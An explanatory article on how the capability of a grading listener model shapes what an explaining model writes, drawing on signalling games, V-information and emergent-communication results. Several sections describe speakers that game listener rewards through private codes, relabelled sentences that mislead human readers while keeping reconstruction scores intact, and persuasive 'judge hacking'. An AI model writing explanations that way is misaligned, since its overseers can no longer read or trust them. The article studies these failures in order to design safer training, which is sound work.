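# How the capability of the listener shapes what an explaining model says

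## The explaining model and its listener

An explaining model is a language model that writes text to account for an answer, a solution to a problem, a position in an argument, or the internal state of another model. Such text is hard to grade because explanations have no answer key, and hiring people to read hundreds of thousands of them costs too much. Researchers therefore often give the explanation to a second party, usually another language model, and grade it by how well that party performs after reading it. The explaining model is the speaker, the second party is the listener, and the text is the message.

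An explaining model is trained to write for the listener that grades it, but the reader who matters is often someone else, such as an auditor or a doctor who later wants to rely on the explanation. Because training fits the explanations to what the listener can and can't detect, the listener's capability should affect what that person finds in them, though the direction of the effect isn't obvious.

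### A listener's score as a reward

Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a model to predict which of two computer-generated images people would prefer. (A VLM, or vision-language model, takes pictures as well as text.) The model looks at both images, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. A second model, the listener, then gets the same images and the same reasoning, with the final answer cut off. The researchers read off the probability p that the listener gives to the image people really did prefer, and they compute

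reward = format + 0.5 × correct + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5)

Here "format" is 1 if the output has the right layout, and "correct" is 1 if the speaker's own answer is right. The last term adds 0.2 if the listener assigns the right image a probability of 90% after reading the reasoning, and nothing if that probability is 50% or less.

The speaker learns from this number by reinforcement learning, a form of large-scale trial and error. For each pair of images, the speaker writes ten attempts, and each attempt gets a reward. The training procedure compares each reward with the average of the ten, then adjusts the speaker's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour) to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Nobody marks which sentence made an attempt good. Wording that tends to raise the reward becomes more common, whether or not anyone intended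 it.

This experiment uses a fixed listener, whose weights stay the same while the speaker's change. A co-trained listener would instead update along with the speaker and could learn the speaker's habits.

How to define the listener's success is a separate and consequential choice. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a speaker's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and had three listener models continue each fragment to an answer. The speaker earned a point each time a listener's answer matched the speaker's own, up to a maximum of nine. The true answer did not affect this score, so a speaker that led all three listeners to its own mistake would get full marks. The researchers trained for correctness in a separate step.

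### The signalling game

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) describes the simplest form of this arrangement. A sender sees the state of the world but can only produce a sign. A receiver sees only the sign, and acts. Both gain when the act fits the state. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes the sender's and receiver's behavior as rules. The sender's rule maps states to signs, the receiver's rule maps signs to acts, and the payoff depends only on the two rules combined.

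Lewis's example was Paul Revere, who had to prepare Boston's defences while a sexton in a church tower watched for the British army. One lantern meant an attack by land, and two meant an attack by sea. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone give each man a payoff of 1 if both follow this code, 1 if both follow the reverse code, and 0 if they follow different codes. A single lantern means "land" only because the pair has settled on that convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a convention as an "arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem". This one perpetuates itself because neither man can do better by switching alone.

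The number of equally good codes grows quickly with the number of states. With n states and n signs, n! codes (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) earn the same payoff. That is 2 codes for Revere and 3,628,800 for a pair with ten states to tell apart.

An arrangement in which no information passes can also be stable. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern every night, whatever he sees, and Revere ignores the tower and prepares for whichever attack is more likely. Neither gains by changing only his own behavior, because Revere wouldn't see a second lantern and would learn nothing from watching a signal that never changes.

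Lewis assumed rational players who know a good deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later dropped that assumption, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith list reinforcement learning among the processes that can lead a speaker and listener to a shared code without either reasoning about the other. The game therefore applies even when both are software. Language models already start with a code, the English they learned from human text, but a reward that depends only on the listener's success does nothing to keep them using it.

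A farmer across the river can also see the tower. If he has never heard of the code, he learns nothing from two lanterns. If he has the code backwards, he confidently goes to the wrong place. A person who reads a speaker's messages after training is in the farmer's position. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes the same comparison for speakers that are trained with one listener and then used with another.

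### Five kinds of listener

A language model turns input words into output words by working with long lists of numbers, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls activations. Activations carry whatever the model has worked out so far, but a person looking at them sees only digits. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation.

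| Listener | What it receives | What it must do | What earns the speaker its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | The message alone | Rebuild the thing described, such as an activation | A close match between the rebuilt thing and the original |
| Simulator | An explanation of a model's behaviour and a new input for that model | Predict the model's output | Accurate predictions, ideally compared with predictions made without the explanation |
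| Verifier | A problem and one proposed solution | Score whether the solution is correct | A high score, usually on condition that the solution is in fact correct |
| Judge | A question, the candidate answers and arguments for them | Choose an answer | The judge choosing the answer the speaker argued for |
| Student | Explanations, worked examples or labels | Learn from them, then do new tasks alone | The student's results on the new tasks |

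*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives the clearest example of the simulator's job. It proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar question with some detail changed. The observer does this once with the model's explanation and once without it. The explanation gets credit only for how much it improves the prediction.

The judge commonly works in one of two formats, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses both. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The verifier reads only one solution, with no opposing argument or rival answer to compare it with. Prover-verifier games train a speaker to write solutions that such a listener can check.

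Real experiments don't always fit in one row. The image listener of Gambashidze and colleagues is a judge, since it chooses between two images after reading a case for one of them. The listeners of Sivakumaran and colleagues are closest to simulators, because what counts is whether they match the speaker's answer, but they read part of the reasoning on the original question instead of answering a new one. A person can fill any of these roles except decoding an activation, since nobody can read a paragraph and write down thousands of numbers from it. The listener in that role is therefore always a model, and the explanation is intended for a different reader.

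### Four things that go by the name of capability

Listeners can be strong or weak on at least four scales, though researchers talk as if there were only one. An experiment that varies one of them may provide little evidence about the others.

Reasoning ability is what the listener can work out from the message. If a speaker writes only that 91 isn't prime, a listener good at arithmetic can find 7 × 13, but a weaker one needs the factors in the text.

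A listener's background knowledge affects which descriptions it can understand. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas. The second phrase works only for a listener who already knows the nickname, because reasoning can't replace that knowledge.

The third part of a listener's capability is the ability to adapt to the speaker. A co-trained listener can adapt a great deal, because if the speaker drifts towards odd wording, training adjusts the listener's weights to match. A fixed listener can't adapt this way, however clever it is. People can learn a stranger's shorthand, but they need examples and some sign of when they have guessed wrong.

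Access to other evidence differs from the rest of these factors because it depends more on the set-up than on the listener. The image listener sees the images, so it may favour the correct answer without using the reasoning, and the speaker then gets credit for a message that had no effect. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues include tasks in which only the debaters can read an article, so the judge depends on what they choose to quote.

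The debate literature already draws part of this distinction. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) separates "capability asymmetric" debates, such as GPT-4-Turbo arguing before the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, from "information asymmetric" ones, in which every party is the same model but the judge can't see the text that settles the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap more broadly. Its AI judges rank below the debater on general benchmarks, and its human judges have no expertise in the topic. This is closer to the real gap between people and advanced systems, which won't consist of lacking access to a text. But a benchmark rank reflects both reasoning and knowledge, so when a low-ranked judge fails, we can't tell which of the two it lacked.

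A single listener can be strong on some of these scales and have nothing on another, in which case neither "strong" nor "weak" describes it well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder whose decoder starts as a copy of the model it helps to explain, without the later layers. The decoder therefore shares much of that model's background knowledge. It also adapts to the speaker because the two are trained jointly, but its only input is the text.

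### Messages that work for the listener and fail the reader

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answers "Austin." Its reward depends on a listener reaching the same answer from its explanation. A good message would be "Dallas is in Texas, so the answer is the capital of Texas." Three other kinds of message could earn the reward.

An explaining model can adapt to its listener in three ways. Suppose it has to explain that Dallas is in Texas, so the answer is the capital of Texas. It might give a cue, a short message such as "Lone Star" that works only because the listener already knows most of the content. It might use a private code, in which the wording means one thing to the trained listener and another in ordinary English. If the pair had drifted into using "Ohio" for Texas, the explanation would read, "Dallas is in Ohio, so the answer is the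 capital of Ohio." Or it might give a degraded message, made vaguer, simpler or merely more persuasive because the listener can't use anything better, such as "It's a well-known southern capital, as any geography teacher would confirm."

The cue, the private code and the degraded message fail human readers in different ways. A reader baffled by a cue at least knows they don't understand it. The private code is in plain, grammatical English, so a reader who didn't know where Dallas is would believe something false, with no warning. The degraded message is easy to read and mostly true, but it contains hardly anything to check.

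Ease of reading is a poor guide by itself, so legibility should be judged separately from coverage. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's written reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether the person who asked the question can follow it. It gives a separate score for coverage, meaning whether the reasoning includes all the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning can be fully legible on this scale while being confused or uninformative, and it can have full coverage but no legibility if every step is present in a language the user doesn't speak. Someone who has to act on the text needs to do more than follow it, so a useful standard of legibility should specify the reader and test whether that reader can use the content and notice errors in it.

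A message is faithful if it is true of the thing it explains, whoever is reading. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation that describes an internal state as active on apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the second part is changed to say that the model is guessing the reader's social class, the explanation is just as easy to read and may point to the same state just as well, but it gives a different account of what the state does. Conversely, a correct explanation written in an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, is faithful but useless to nearly everyone.

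Some researchers define faithfulness in terms of the listener. Sivakumaran and colleagues treat it as a property of speaker and listener together, where a faithful explanation lets the listener reach the speaker's conclusion without seeing the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ties it to how well an explanation helps predict the speaker's behaviour. Both definitions have the advantage of being measurable. But a speaker and listener who share a private code could meet the first without the explanation being faithful, and an explanation can meet the second by naming something that merely correlates with the real cause. A listener's success is therefore evidence of faithfulness, but the strength of that evidence varies.

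### Two hypotheses about the listener

The first hypothesis is that a strong listener permits short cues that people cannot read. If "Lone Star" serves the listener as well as a full sentence does, the two messages earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither. The speaker would shift to the cue only because of something else, such as a penalty on length or drift over many rounds of training. A designer might also discourage such cues by penalising text that strays from ordinary English. The hypothesis would be weaker if speakers with strong listeners kept writing usable explanations even when shorter messages earned more reward.

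The second view is that a weak listener forces the speaker to write legible messages. The speaker gets no reward for a message with gaps the listener can't fill, so it has to spell things out, which also helps a person with about the same abilities as the listener. The rival view is that a weak listener only degrades the message. Some content will be beyond the listener however carefully it is worded, and the speaker gets no reward for including what the listener can't use. It is then easier for the speaker to drop the difficult part or to play on the listener's prejudices. Carro and colleagues call the latter judge hacking when the listener is a judge.

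Which view is more plausible probably depends on how the listener is weak. If it lacks background knowledge, the speaker can add a sentence that supplies the missing fact. If it can't adapt, the speaker has a reason to stay with ordinary English. The worrying case is a listener that reasons poorly, because longer and plainer steps help it only up to a point, beyond which the rival view looks right.

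Both views predict that text will look simpler as the listener gets weaker, so readability ratings can't show which is right. A better test is to give people the messages, with errors planted in some. If weaker listeners make the explaining model write more clearly, readers should catch more of the errors in messages written for those listeners, and the difficult content should still be there. If weaker listeners only degrade the messages, the content will shrink and readers won't catch more errors.

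## Working out what message a given listener rewards

A designer can predict much about the messages before training. One way is to list the kinds of message a speaker might send, estimate how the listener would interpret each, and see which scores highest. Doing this properly requires a measure of information that depends on the listener.

### Information that a particular reader can use

The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. For such a reader, an encrypted letter contains as much information as the plain one, because the reader could break the cipher. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure without that assumption, called predictive V-information, where V is the set of prediction rules the reader can use.

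Say the reader has to guess Y, the correct account of what some model is doing. Each rule in V takes a message, or a blank, and gives a probability to every possible account. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the rule gave to the truth. That is 0 bits for a certain and correct guess, 1 bit for a probability of one half and 6 bits for one in 64. Then

H(Y) = the lowest average loss of any rule in V, given a blank

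H(Y | X) = the lowest average loss of any rule in V, given the message X

V-information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

V-information is therefore how much the message lowers the reader's best achievable loss. If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's measure. Xu and colleagues also require V to include rules that ignore the message, so V-information is never negative. A more capable reader has lower losses both with the message and without it, so it may gain less from the message than a weaker reader does.

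Suppose there are 64 equally likely accounts and the speaker sends "k17" for the seventeenth. Without a message, the best a reader can do is give each account a probability of 1/64, which is a loss of 6 bits. A reader with the codebook gives the right account a probability of 1 and loses nothing, so the message carries 6 bits for that reader. A reader without the codebook still can't do better than 1/64 for each account, so the loss stays at 6 bits and the message carries 0 bits.

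The answer depends on whether V includes what the reader could learn or only what it can do now. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates V-information by training one copy of a model to predict Y from the messages and another to predict it from blanks, then subtracting the first copy's loss on new examples from the second's. Almost any language model can memorise a 64-entry codebook during that training, so this method would credit "k17" with nearly 6 bits even if the model couldn't interpret it before training. That figure is right for a co-trained listener but not for a fixed one, whose V should contain only its present way of reading the message and the option of ignoring it.

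A real reader may also fail to ignore the text. If someone reads a private code literally, gives 95% to the wrong account and spreads the other 5% evenly, their loss is 10.3 bits, which is 4.3 bits worse than with no message. The V-information is still zero, because it is based on the best rule available, which here is to ignore the text. The pointwise version of the measure, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced for single examples, can go negative. A designer should look at both, since an average near zero might hide misleading messages.

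In Shannon's theory, processing a message can't add information to it. Processing can add usable information, however, because decrypting a letter makes it far more useful to a person. The same reasoning justifies writing explanations. Denamganaï notes that an explanation of an activation can't contain more information about a fact than the activation does, but it could make the fact easier to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a later theory on the same idea. One of its examples is the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, which looks like pure noise to any reader with realistic computing power who lacks the key.

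Differences between readers of the same text also appear outside the laboratory. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) found that product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, became more informative to a machine after ChatGPT's release, with no detectable change for people. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each listing, and trained a smaller model to predict the decision with and without the listing's text. Listings from after the release carried 0.143 bits more about the decision than earlier ones, when the largest possible rise was 0.355. For human readers the change was −0.015 bits, too small to distinguish from zero. The human figure came from a different method, in which people estimated how predictable their own choices were, and the data can't show why sellers' writing changed.

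One model can sometimes stand in for another as the listener. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that different models' scores for individual examples had a correlation above 0.80 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on a test of grammar. How well a model stands in for the intended human reader probably varies by task too.

### Four listeners and four best messages

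Take an invented example, with invented numbers throughout. There are 64 equally likely accounts of what a model is doing, in 8 topics of 8. The speaker knows the correct account and sends a message, the listener picks one of the 64, and

reward = chance of a correct pick − 0.01 × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The speaker can send a meaningless one-token code, a two-token label that names the topic, a three-token allusion like "Lone Star", or a 20-token sentence that fully describes the account. Each cell below gives the listener's chance of picking correctly, followed by the reward.

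| Message | Co-trained decoder | Fixed expert reader | Fixed ordinary reader | Fixed weak reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 1 token | 100%, 0.99 | 1.6%, 0.006 | 1.6%, 0.006 | 1.6%, 0.006 |
| Topic label, 2 tokens | 12.5%, 0.105 | 12.5%, 0.105 | 12.5%, 0.105 | 12.5%, 0.105 |
| Allusion, 3 tokens | 100%, 0.97 | 95%, 0.92 | 12.5%, 0.095 | 1.6%, −0.014 |
| Sentence, 20 tokens | 100%, 0.80 | 100%, 0.80 | 90%, 0.70 | 10%, −0.10 |
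| Best message | Code | Allusion | Sentence | Topic label |

The co-trained decoder can learn what any token stands for, so it rewards the shortest message that separates all 64 accounts. The expert can only guess at the code, which it has never seen, but it gets nearly everything from the allusion. The ordinary reader gets only the topic from the allusion, which leaves eight possible accounts, so it needs the sentence. The weak reader has trouble following the sentence and does slightly better with a label that leaves out most of the content.

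If an ordinary person reads the messages after training, they pick the right account 1.6% of the time when the speaker trained with the decoder, 12.5% with the expert, 90% with the ordinary reader and 12.5% with the weak reader. Training with the expert or the weak reader leaves this person equally uninformed, even though the two are at opposite ends of the range.

The example also gives a threshold for the disagreement over whether weak listeners lead to full explanations or vague ones. The speaker gets a higher reward for the full sentence than for the vague label only when the weak reader can use the sentence to pick correctly more than 30.5% of the time (0.305 − 0.20 = 0.105). A designer can therefore test a candidate listener before any training by giving it good explanations written by people and measuring how often it picks correctly. If it fails on those, it will probably reward worse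 explanations.

The units of the reward also matter. For the weak reader, the label's 12.5% and the sentence's 10% look close, but in bits the label is worth 3, because it rules out 56 of the 64 accounts, and the sentence is worth only about 0.15 if the reader spreads its remaining doubt evenly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of a signal as the improvement in the best expected payoff, for any kind of payoff. Frey and Ethayarajh prove that maximising V-information also maximises the best achievable payoff when that payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. For any other reward, it's safer to calculate a message's value in the reward's own units.

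### Taking away the charge for length

Without the penalty of 0.01 per token, the code, the allusion and the sentence all earn 1.00 from the co-trained decoder, so the reward allows the code but doesn't favour it. The expert now favours the sentence, at 1.00 against 0.95 for the allusion. The weak reader's best message is still the topic label, at 0.125 against 0.10. In this example, then, the length penalty is why the allusion was best for the expert, but removing it doesn't improve the message for the weak reader, who is held back by its own limits.

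The charge at which the rewarded message changes depends on the listener. Any charge above zero makes the decoder favour the code. The expert switches from rewarding the sentence to rewarding the allusion at about 0.003 per token. The ordinary reader rewards the sentence until the charge reaches about 0.043 per token, then rewards the topic label. A designer who wants short explanations can therefore safely use a much higher charge with an ordinary reader than with a more capable one.

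In many training runs, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model settles ties between messages that earn the same reward. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the speaker's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result of such training is

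final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The formula holds wherever the reward comes from: *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to human preferences and to automatic checks of correctness alike.

If the code and the sentence earn equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel and the odds between the two messages don't change. A language model that begins by writing English should therefore keep writing English. With the length penalty restored, the code earns 0.19 more. Suppose the starting model is a million times more likely to write a clear sentence than the code. At β = 0.1, the extra reward multiplies the code's odds by exp(1.9), or about 7, so the sentence is still far more likely. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by exp(19), or about 180 million, so the code becomes about 180 times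 more likely than the sentence.

These figures describe the ideal end point, which real training may not reach. A speaker that learns from ten attempts at a time may never try a message with odds of one in a million, so it can't learn from that message's reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the best strategy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring messages, and if several tie, the objective doesn't distinguish between them.

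### Relabelling the messages

This kind of tie can occur even without a meaningless code. The speaker can attach fluent English sentences of normal length to the wrong things and lose no reward, as Denamganaï proves for natural language autoencoders.

Let S be the speaker, D the decoder and h the activation that S describes. Let σ be a relabelling, a rule that replaces every text with some text and never gives two texts the same replacement. Because of that condition another rule, σ⁻¹, can undo it. Now change both halves of the pair. The new speaker writes whatever S would have written and then applies σ. The new decoder applies σ⁻¹ to what it receives and then reads it as D would. The rebuilt activation is

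D(σ⁻¹(σ(S(h)))) = D(S(h))

which is exactly what the original pair produced. Any score that depends only on how the rebuilt activations compare with the originals must therefore be the same for both pairs, however the researcher chooses to compare them.

A person who reads the new speaker's text doesn't apply σ⁻¹. Denamganaï then argues that this person gets the same score from the relabelled text as a reader who applies σ to every text before interpreting it would get from the original. What anyone outside the pair learns therefore depends on whether their reading matches the pair's convention, and the reconstruction score doesn't show whether it does. In Denamganaï's example, σ swaps each claim in a true account with the corresponding claim in a false rival account. Someone who takes the words at face value then prefers the rival, but the reconstruction score doesn't change.

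Suppose the pair shifts the meanings of the 64 sentences by one, so that the sentence for account 1 now means account 2, and so on, with the last sentence now meaning account 1. The co-trained decoder still picks correctly every time. The ordinary reader, who used to be right 90% of the time, now confidently picks the neighbouring account. If that reader's old mistakes were spread evenly, they are now right 0.16% of the time, about a tenth as often as someone guessing at random. This shifted code is one of 64!, or roughly 10⁸⁹, that work equally well for the pair. Estimating V-information by training a new reader on the messages wouldn't reveal the shift, because the new reader would learn the shifted meanings.

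The argument applies only if the listener adapts, because a fixed decoder would keep reading the sentences in the old way and the score would fall. The decoder must also be able to learn the relabelling. It could easily learn to swap 64 sentences, but no network could memorise an arbitrary shuffle of every possible English text, so the realistic danger is a few systematic swaps. Finally, the proof compares relabelled versions of one pair. Denamganaï points out that good reconstruction and readable text could still go together among the pairs that training produces, and in his experiments he found signs of a private convention in only one of two autoencoders.

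A drift penalty gives some protection here, as long as it compares the speaker with the starting model on the same input. If the starting model can roughly identify what an activation contains, it gives the swapped sentence a low probability, so the penalty is large. A check that only tests whether the text is good English would not detect the swap.

Another approach is to make private conventions useless during training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a similar relabelling identity for agents that have to cooperate with strangers. In their simplest game, two players who can't confer each pull one of ten levers, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that practise together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but agents from separate training runs that each favour one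 of the nine would match only about one time in nine. Other-play shuffles the nine interchangeable levers during practice, so favouring a particular one doesn't help, and the agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever, as does a stranger trained the same way.

The one-token codes are like the nine levers, and the clear sentence is like the tenth, slightly less rewarding but usable with a new partner. But to apply other-play to explanations, a designer has to specify which messages are interchangeable. If the designer shuffles only the codes, the speaker can still relabel its sentences, and if the designer shuffles the sentences too, the speaker has no way to communicate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes both problems: the environment's symmetries limit what other-play can achieve, and removing arbitrary conventions doesn't by itself determine what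 the agents should coordinate around.

A simpler remedy is to average the co-trained decoder's score with that of a fixed ordinary reader. Without a length penalty, an honest sentence then scores 0.95, while the code and the shifted sentence score about 0.5 each. With the penalty, the honest sentence still beats the code, 0.75 to 0.50. The decoder can still adapt freely, but half of the reward now depends on what the words ordinarily mean. If the ordinary reader is a model, this protects people only to the extent that the model reads as they do.

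### A speaker that plans for its listener

Training leads a speaker towards its listener's best message by trial and error. People do something similar on purpose, and the rational speech acts model is a standard mathematical account of how. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the speaker's rule as

P(message | account) ∝ exp(α × [log L(account | message) − cost of message])

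where L is the probability that the listener gives to the account after reading, and α sets how strictly the speaker sticks to the best option. Suppose a speaker wants to point out a blue circle that sits beside a blue square and a green square, and can use only one word. "Blue" leaves a literal listener at 50% and "circle" leaves no doubt. With α = 1 and equal costs, the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue".

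The listener can reason about the speaker in turn. On hearing "blue", it leans towards the square by 60% to 40%, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". But a cue relies on what the listener already expects, so "blue" might be enough to convey the blue circle if the listener already had strong reasons to expect it.

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) uses this model with a constant cost per word, similar to the charge in the 64-account example. With a cost of 0.01 per token, the speaker's rule ranks the same message first for each of the four listeners. The rule also has the same form as the result of training with a drift penalty. In that training, the starting model's probabilities take the place of the cost, so wording with a low probability under the starting model is penalized.

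Das, Demberg and Feit tested a speaker of this kind on people in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026). The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. A briefing before each scene told them about some of the problems to come. For half of the participants, a planning program used the briefing to decide how much to say in its spoken alerts. It would say "battery low" to someone who expected trouble with drone 3's battery, and would name the drone for someone who didn't.

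People's first click after these shortened alerts was right 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29% that the words alone would have given. By the end of each scene, they had resolved 95.3% of the shortened alerts and 97.9% of the full ones, and they responded about half a second sooner to the short ones. They did worse with the most ambiguous alerts, catching 72.7% of the problems that each could refer to. So people can read cues well when the speaker has judged their knowledge correctly. This planner had an unusual advantage because the experimenters wrote the briefings and could tell it what each person had heard. In the 64-account example, a speaker that mistakes an ordinary reader for an expert will send the allusion, and the reader will have a one-in-eight chance of picking the right account.

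## Choosing the listener's size and whether it learns: results from signalling games

The 64-account example assumes that training finds the message that earns the most reward, and it doesn't settle which message training picks when several tie. Experiments in emergent communication, a field in which small neural networks invent their own code, show what training does in practice. The game is nearly always a version of Lewis's signalling game in which the speaker sends a string of meaningless symbols and the listener, usually a decoder, has to reconstruct an object that only the speaker can see. Both networks start with random weights, so they have no English for training to preserve or erode. Because these networks take little compute to train, researchers can train dozens of pairs and change one thing about the listener at a time.

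### Message length

In human languages common words tend to be short, a pattern that linguists call Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, checked whether networks would arrive at the same pattern. Their speaker had to name 1,000 inputs, and the commonest came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. A message could run to 30 symbols, including a compulsory end mark, and length cost nothing. These are the average lengths with an alphabet of 40 symbols, weighted by how often each input occurred:

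| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
| The 1,000 commonest Arabic words | 3.1 |
| The 1,000 commonest English words | 3.7 |
| Networks that pay for length | 7.2 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Networks that don't pay for length | 29.4 |

When nothing penalized long messages, the networks made their messages nearly as long as allowed and used the longest ones for the most common inputs. Much of that length was one symbol repeated.

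To find out why, the researchers looked at networks before any training. An untrained speaker picks symbols at random, so its messages are only about as long as random typing would make them, and the preference for longer messages had to come from somewhere else. The researchers fed several codes to 50 untrained listeners and measured how far apart the messages were in each listener's internal representations. The trained speakers' long messages were furthest apart, so they would be the easiest for a new listener to distinguish. The speaker probably moves towards messages its listener can already distinguish, with no pressure to keep them short. This explanation is an inference from the distances, since nobody trained a speaker with a listener that didn't separate long messages more easily.

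In the 64-account example, a co-trained decoder gave equal rewards to the short code and the long sentence when there was no penalty for length. Here the listener's starting bias broke the tie in favour of longer messages.

A penalty for each symbol cut the average message length to 7.2 and gave the common inputs shorter messages. In a version with 1,000 symbols, doubling the penalty brought the code close to the shortest possible, but with a still larger penalty the networks couldn't learn to communicate at all. A year later, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux built a system called LazImpa, which got short codes by combining a "lazy" speaker, which was penalized for length, with an "impatient" listener, which had to guess before the message was complete. Impatience rewards the speaker for putting the useful symbols first, but it is a feature of the listener's task and has little to do with how capable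 the listener is.

So these games agree with the 64-account example: a capable listener permits terse messages, but it takes some price on length or delay to make them worth sending. A later experiment with real English fits this account. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, T5, summarise a passage for a second copy of T5 that other researchers had trained to answer questions. This listener answered a question about the passage from the summary alone, and its weights never changed. The score was

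(1 − λ) × overlap with the true answer − λ × (summary length ÷ passage length)

where λ sets the price of length. At λ = 0 the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70% of it, because more text gave the listener more to work with. As λ rose, they turned telegraphic and lost function words such as "the" and "of". The listener barely needed those words. When the researchers deleted very common words from the original passages, its accuracy fell only slightly.

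Stöpler and colleagues also tried penalizing surprisal, which is how improbable the text is to the listener. Clipped, ungrammatical phrases are improbable, so leaving out words no longer reduces the penalty as much. The summaries kept most of their ordinary grammar with this penalty. A designer who wants shorter explanations could therefore penalize surprisal under a model of normal English. However, no people read these summaries, so the experiment can't show how much the missing words would have mattered to human readers.

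### The size of the listener

Much of this field concerns whether a code is compositional, meaning that it builds messages from parts that each keep their meaning, as "red circle" does. An outsider can work out a compositional code from a modest number of examples, but has to learn each message separately in a holistic code, which gives every object an unrelated message.

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, give an example of how memory affects the choice of code. With five colours and five shapes, a holistic code can number the 25 combinations using 5 bits, but the speaker and listener must each remember 25 entries. A compositional code needs 3 bits for the colour and 3 for the shape, so it's one bit longer, but each has only 10 entries to remember. A pair with plenty of memory can use the shorter, less orderly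 code.

Their experiment used six concepts with ten possible values each, which gives a million combinations. Numbering every combination takes 20 bits, while encoding each concept separately takes 24. The researchers varied the message length from 19 to 25 bits and the combined size of the speaker and listener networks from about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters. They expected small networks to fail, large ones to memorise, and those in between to find a compositional code.

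The results show a lower limit on network size but not an upper one. With at least 22 bits, some runs with up to about 366,000 parameters failed to cover all the combinations, while nearly every larger run succeeded. As an exception, one speaker-listener pair with 971,400 parameters memorised its training combinations, scoring 100% on those and 0% on new ones. Larger networks could also solve the task with fewer bits than they would need to give each concept its own slot. Extra capacity therefore made a short, holistic code possible, but large networks with enough bits mostly stayed compositional. Because the speaker and listener grew together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the listener's size.

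Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, varied the speaker's and listener's sizes separately. Two speakers described objects to two listeners in random pairings, and each object had four attributes with four possible values each. Each network had between 64 and 1,024 hidden units, and the researchers looked at the ratio of the speaker's size to the listener's. In other runs, they kept the sizes equal and slowed one side's learning by skipping some of its updates. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the property always rises with the ratio and 0 means no trend.

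| Property of the code | Larger speaker relative to listener | Faster speaker relative to listener |
|---|---|---|
| The two speakers use similar messages | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Each speaker sticks to one message per object | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| The code is compositional | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Listeners succeed on unseen objects | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Pairs with a relatively small listener had a more stable and somewhat more compositional code, but they handled new objects about as well as other pairs. Enlarging both networks by the same factor had no notable effect. This favours the view that a weak listener leads to better messages, at least when the weakness is a smaller network.

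Listener size had its effect partly through one kind of capability, the speed of learning. When the researchers paired new listeners with a trained speaker whose weights they had frozen, listeners with 512, 128 and 32 units needed about 50, 100 and 250 batches of examples to reach 95% accuracy. All of them ended up equally accurate. On the four scales of capability, a small listener in this game is therefore weak at adapting, and the task doesn't test its reasoning or knowledge.

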